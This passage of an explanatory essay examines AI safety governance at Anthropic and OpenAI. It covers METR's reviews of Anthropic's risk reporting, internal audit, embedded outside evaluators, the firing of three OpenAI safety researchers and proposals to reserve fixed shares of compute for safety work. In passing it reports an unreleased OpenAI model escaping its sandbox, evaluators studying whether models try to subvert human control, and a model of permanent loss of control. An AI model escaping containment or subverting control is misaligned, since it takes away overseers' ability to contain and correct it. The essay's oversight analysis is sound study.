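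Anthropic's experts do not seem to have hidden the more worrying possibility from the executives who allocate resources, since the private version included it. The public got a more reassuring account. This is a kind of restraint, but it differs from that of the NASA engineers, whose worries never reached the managers in charge of the flight.

In November METR published two assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

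The second assessment drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

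Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He may be right, though the redactions would also suit a company that only wanted to protect its lead. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

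Five days after METR's assessments, Anthropic reported in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. METR's criticism may have contributed to this conclusion, but Anthropic had already warned investors in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

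A day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. The difference matters because outside review is compulsory for reports on models that cross the threshold. It is unclear whether any current model does, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy.

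A finding that Anthropic has crossed the threshold commits the company to delay development if it has a significant lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This gives executives a reason to put off the finding. The finding also strengthens the case for the expensive security and oversight work that Anthropic plans for this stage, which gives safety teams a reason to want it sooner. The threshold's definition is loose enough for either group's interests to influence the finding. In the one dispute that outsiders have examined, the public estimate was too low.

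### An auditor who reports to the board

METR, an outside reviewer, sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, while an internal audit function would be inside the company all year. At many large companies, the teams that build a product manage its risks day to day, specialist risk staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. The auditors report directly to the board, so executives cannot decide which findings the directors hear about.

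Schuett argued in 2023 that AI companies should have internal auditors, who could find risk management that does not work and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger. Auditors could also be a contact for whistleblowers, who might otherwise have to choose between staying silent and going to the press. They could check the safety team's work without repeating all of its tests, for example by asking how the team chose its survey sample. An auditor might also have noticed the miscounted answer before METR did.

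Internal auditing's rules on funding address the conflict of interest more directly than Anthropic's policy does. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, the board approves the audit function's budget and plan, and the appointment and removal of its head. The head must tell the board if the function lacks the resources to do its job. Auditors may not give assurance on work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so a safety researcher who moved to internal audit could not immediately audit her own evaluations.

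Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. The policy does not require that the reviewers report to the board or that the board approve their budget.

An internal auditor could also check whether the safety team pads its resource requests, which outside reviewers of a risk report do not have to do. The auditor would have access to the requests, project plans and usage records. Outsiders do not have these records for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

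Internal auditors also have a conflict of interest, because each weakness they find is an argument for more auditors. But they have less incentive to exaggerate problems than a safety team does, because an auditor who reports that the company's tests are too weak does not receive the compute for better ones.

Internal auditors are also still employees. Leike objected to having his own team audit OpenAI because an auditor has to be independent of the company, and that objection applies to internal auditors too. An internal auditor who owned shares in Anthropic would fail the test the company sets for external reviewers. Schuett himself warns that senior management can capture an audit function, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Gomez and colleagues consider hiring an outside firm for some or all of the work, which could bring in scarce specialists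 but would also give more people access to sensitive information.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, requires signatories' management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, information and compute. The code gives no amount or percentage, and what counts as appropriate depends on how large the risk is, which the company's own staff usually estimate. A safety team requesting resources and an executive who thinks the request is too large can therefore both cite the code.

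### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators much closer access to its work, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's work is separate from the assessments METR published in November, which had begun months earlier.

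Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

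| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level | METR |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

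SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so a favourable review from it would be weaker evidence than one from METR. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

The evaluators also differ in who pays them. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also needs for its research and engineering. This is close to the separate funding that investigators recommended for NASA's technical authority after the Columbia accident. But METR still depends on Anthropic for continued access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company, though its November criticism suggests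 that this has not silenced it.

Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard that would rule out Accenture.

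Anthropic's criterion is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may well meet this criterion. But the partners who run the joint business could lose a lot if their colleagues published a damaging report. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled, and is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

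### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend partly on what employees tell them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after a dispute about employees' contacts with outside evaluators. The three made their dismissals public on 8 October.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company's head of safety had told him OpenAI no longer trusted him. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor how its AI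 agents reason.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied the accusation and called the reasons for the dismissals a pretext. The three also wrote to the company's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

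OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that being able to monitor advanced models is important, and promised to embed outside assessors. OpenAI did not publish details of the breach, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

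Both accounts are consistent with the researchers having told METR something that they considered part of their work and OpenAI considered confidential. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and OpenAI's instructions to Korbak about what he could share to judge who was right. If people who had shared similar information with a commercial partner kept their jobs, that would support the researchers. Evidence that the researchers had passed on material unrelated to METR's investigation would support OpenAI.

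Whoever is right, other employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, may avoid even permitted conversations with an assessor. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without discussing the three individuals, by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside assessors.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can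 use unreleased models, source code, training data and technical documents, depending on the assessment.

Each organisation has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's review is the closest of the four to an audit of the safety team's work.

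Goodfire is less independent. It will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire turned the idea down. If so, Goodfire may value its independence, but it also knows that OpenAI could still buy it.

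Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. The limits on conversations are the clearest example. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read the company's internal messages.

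OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A list of approved contacts also protects the people on it, because they know they may talk to an assessor. But it leaves out employees who have noticed a problem management doesn't know about or would prefer to ignore. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would give those employees a safer way to speak.

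OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Apollo cannot use an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

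None of the four assessments covers the resources that OpenAI's safety teams request or receive. Transluce will judge whether the company's alignment evaluations are good enough, but if it finds that a test was too small, it may not learn whether the team designed it badly or asked for more compute and was refused. The team's original request would show which happened, and an assessor already working on site could ask to see it.

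## Fixed shares of compute for safety work

The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do not check whether safety teams request too many or too few resources. A company can make that question matter less by reserving a percentage of its compute for safety work before anyone estimates how dangerous the next model is.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and reserves 10 per cent for its safety team. The team gets 100 units whether it reports high or low risk, so it can't get more compute by exaggerating the risk, and executives can't respond to an unwelcome estimate by cutting its allocation. A cap of 100 units would prevent only the exaggeration, because executives could still grant the team 20.

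A high risk estimate can still get the staff who produce it into trouble, since it may delay a release and annoy the people who decide on promotions. Within the safety group, the staff who test for biological weapons and the staff who study deception also compete for parts of the same 100 units, and each team can overstate the danger it studies.

Someone also has to choose the 10 per cent figure, and the obvious basis is the size of the risk. If the company reviews the share every year and relies on the safety team's risk report, each review again gives the team an incentive to overstate the risk. That is still better than having the incentive at every request, because a board can take outside advice on one large decision but hardly on dozens of small ones.

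### What companies have disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. For research that AI agents carried out, the figure was 12 per cent. Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute and that embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

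Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. But Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic normally plans its compute as a single pool and not by individual workload.

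One week is also a short sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a training run using 50 units ends, the safety share rises to 12 per cent with no increase in safety work. Pausing training has the same effect. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety, which is a larger change than a pause alone.

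Anthropic has moved staff as well as chips to safety work. It first transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. A compute share would not reflect these transfers. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs, so people may be the scarcer resource.

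Amodei also delayed the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an AP report carried by WPXI. Neither account mentions a request from a safety team. There may have been one, since the leadership must have learned somehow that these projects needed more people. But the public record shows only what the leadership gave, not how many people the teams may have asked for.

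These were also one-off decisions. Leaders who can move 100 people to safety work in November can move them back in March. With a reserved share, they would at least have to announce that they were changing the rule.

### A share of what

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses invented figures to show how a company might divide its compute. Dean and Larsen both work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

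| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Suppose all the research in the fourth row is safety work. It takes 4 per cent of the company's compute, but 6 per cent of its research compute (4 out of 68). If the company also counts the misuse classifiers as safety work, the figure is 8 per cent of all compute, or 11 per cent of research and classifiers together (8 out of 72). The company could therefore report safety's share of the same week's compute as 4, 6, 8 or 11 per cent.

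Reports of compute shares can easily lose track of which total a percentage refers to, as happened with Anthropic's figures. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". The 6 per cent was a share of research compute, and it covered much more than monitoring. If research used 70 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used about 4 per cent of the total.

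The amount of compute a fixed share provides also depends on when the total is measured. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, whereas a share of current compute grows with the company. If the company's compute doubles every six months, a 10 per cent share provides four times as much after a year.

### What counts as safety work

According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs. If every 100 units of ordinary work need 20 units of monitoring, monitoring uses 20 of every 120 units, or about 17 per cent. A company that counted monitoring as safety work could meet a 10 per cent reserve without doing any safety research.

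Monitoring prevents harm, and OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where people use them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the compute this takes rises as people use the models more. If monitoring and research shared one fixed percentage of compute, a year of heavy product use would leave less for research into the next model's dangers, a problem that separate shares would avoid.

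Work that improves both safety and capability is harder to classify. As part of its November plan, Anthropic is improving its training data and the environments in which models practise tasks, to make models better aligned. These improvements could easily make the models more capable too. Under Anthropic's July method, such a project is capability work if it advances safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work if it had any positive effect on capabilities. A project that mostly helped safety and slightly helped capability would therefore count towards the safety share under Anthropic's definition but not under Dean and Larsen's.

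Dean and Larsen's definition is harder to abuse, but it could discourage some of the most valuable alignment research. A safety team that could spend its share only on projects with no commercial use might avoid work on making models do what people intend, because that work also makes them better products.

Once a share becomes compulsory, a company can also meet it by relabelling existing work as safety work. The safety team might object, or it might accept the label in exchange for some influence over the project. Either way, the company's staff would be judging their own compliance, so someone else would have to check the labels.

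### Disclosure and audit

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who ran it, for how long, on which type of chip, and with what code and data. For a monitoring job, it would also record which work was being monitored. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories, and estimate how much capacity was idle.

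It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and likely error, and an outside auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later using financial disclosures.

Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, which the company would pick at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the chance that at least one of the 30 was a mislabelled project would be about 96 per cent:

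1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 2 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 per cent. These figures also hold only if a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust if companies were under strong pressure to get around it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If they mean 6 percentage points, the error would hardly matter for the large slowdown they designed the audit to verify, in which capabilities work might fall from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent. But it would exceed the 4 per cent that their hypothetical company spends on non-capabilities research, so the audit may be too imprecise to confirm a small safety share.

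Gan notes that the White House Accord, the main voluntary agreement, sets no amount of compute for safety research. Gan also cites a more ambitious 2024 proposal, by Yoshua Bengio and others, that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for slowing development, the first of which is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models. According to Gan, the organisation also proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

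### Gan's model of a reserved share

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to study how much compute should go to safety and which other uses should give it up. The model follows one AI company from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the company allocates 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

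The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, and some comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slow. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share would happen without any dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

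learning per month = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

This equals 1 at the starting share of 5 per cent, about 1.2 at 10 per cent and 1.5 at 20 per cent. Quadrupling the share therefore produces only 50 per cent more learning.

A regulator then chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, subject to a limit on how much customers lose and how long progress is delayed. In the main case, customers may lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Value also follows a square root, so cutting customers from 45 to 35.2 per cent of compute uses up the whole allowance:

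1 − √(35.2 / 45) ≈ 11.5%

That frees enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8 per cent.

Gan takes the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The other probabilities in the table are calculated from this figure and the assumptions above, and are not forecasts.

| Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe in the model |
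|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, then falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

If the model starts from 25 per cent instead, the plan in the last row reduces the probability to 14 per cent.

Gan also asks what the regulator loses by committing to constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability, among other things. In the ten cases where the research does not advance capability, the shares chosen in advance do at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best constant shares chosen with full knowledge. Across these cases, a given division of compute causes the same delay and costs customers the same, and the ranking of the feasible options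 barely changes.

The exception is safety work that also advances capability. In the main case, committing to a share in advance can then leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Such work delays progress less and customers lose less from it, so a regulator who had known that it advances capability could have set a larger safety share. Whether a project serves both purposes therefore affects how large the share should be and whether the project counts towards it.

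This result supports a fixed share less than it seems to. It only compares one constant share with another, and the table shows that even a well-chosen constant share does about 7 points worse than one that starts high and falls. The 13 cases test what happens if safety research turns out better or worse than expected, but they all assume the same underlying danger at each level of capability. The company in the model also has no aims of its own and divides its compute exactly as the regulator instructs, so nobody pads a request or relabels a project.

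A larger share for safety work also leaves less compute for capability research or for customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but delays better models for customers. In Gan's model, this is better than rationing customers if capability research already uses more than about 64 per cent of compute. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent. Gan's result also depends heavily on an assumption about how much customers value extra compute.

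### When the share does not match the need

A fixed share can be too small if the danger grows faster than the company's compute, or if an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face requires more monitoring. It can also be too large if a danger has receded or if the team isn't ready to use the chips, as may have been true of the Superalignment team in 2023.

Suppose the share of compute that safety work really needs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, and the company must choose a share before it knows the need. The table shows the average amount left idle and the average shortage, both as percentages of all compute. The last column counts each missing unit as three times as harmful as an idle one.

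| Reserved share | Idle on average | Short on average | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 5.6 | 17.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 15% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The best choice is 15 per cent, even though more than a third of the reserve would sit idle on average. Some waste is therefore not a strong objection to a fixed share. But the best share would change if the company thought a shortage was as harmful as idle chips, or ten times as harmful, and the safety team is likely to be the main source for that judgement.

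Executives may also treat the share as a ceiling. If a team has 10 per cent of compute reserved but needs 14, they might reply that it already has what the company promised, instead of considering what the work requires. This is most likely where the company has advertised the percentage as proof of its commitment, because outsiders can see that it met the target but not that the target was too low.

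### A floor with reviewed additions

One reply is to make the share a minimum and let the team request more. In the example, 10 per cent would be guaranteed, and only the other 4 percentage points would depend on a review.

A floor reduces the effects of both padding and cuts. Suppose the reviewer always cuts requests by a fifth. Without a floor, an honest team that needs 14 percent of compute gets 11.2. To get 14, it has to request 17.5, which is 3.5 points of padding. With a floor of 10, the reviewer cuts only the 4 points requested above it, so the honest team gets 13.2. To get the full 14, the team has to pad its request by only 1 point. If executives refuse everything above the floor, the team still gets 10 of the 14 points it needs.

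The safety team still both assesses risk and requests its own resources when it asks for compute above the floor, so an independent assessor would be most useful there. An assessor with limited time could skip routine work under the floor and examine only the case for the extra 4 points. The company could also publish how much the team requested above the floor and how much it received, which would make it harder to present the floor as all the team needs.

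The company would also need a rule for compute that the team doesn't use. If returning idle chips led to a lower floor next year, the team would have a reason to run pointless experiments. A better rule would be to lend the chips to other teams and keep the floor unchanged until a scheduled review.

Release rules can give executives their own reason to grant the safety team compute beyond its fixed share. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. If the safety team lacks the compute to finish its tests, the model is delayed. But an impatient executive could also avoid the delay by accepting weaker tests. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. That would help only if both bodies learned what the team had wanted to test.

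### A share tied to measured capability

Another reply is to let the share rise automatically as models become more capable. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes something similar for AI that automates AI research. Once this automation passed a set risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from the dangerous activities to safety research or wider use of existing AI.

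A rule like this needs a measure that neither the safety team nor the executives can easily influence. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, as a shared standard for comparing models and informing safety rules. Perplexity is a number rather than a judgement, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it ignores later training, and that scores are hard to compare because models differ in their data and in how they divide up text. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so a safety share tied to perplexity would hardly have risen in that time, even though OpenAI's models were learning to reason through difficult problems.

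Broader measures require more judgement, which brings back the conflict of interest. If crossing Anthropic's own threshold for automated research also raised the share of compute for safety work from 10 to 20 per cent, its safety team and executives would each have an even stronger interest in how the company interprets that threshold.

Gan's model raises a different problem, because its best plans devote the largest share to safety early and reduce it as capability rises. Early knowledge protects against everything that follows, so waiting for a dangerous result before allocating resources to research misses the months when that research would help most. This assumes that findings about weaker models still apply to stronger ones and that the danger ends after 18 months. If early findings go out of date quickly, the case for a share that rises with capability is stronger.

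Anthropic plans to try a similar reserve, but of access to models instead of a percentage of chips. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Security, alignment and safety staff can use the model during that time, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. They don't have to report a high risk to get this early access, although the company still decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.
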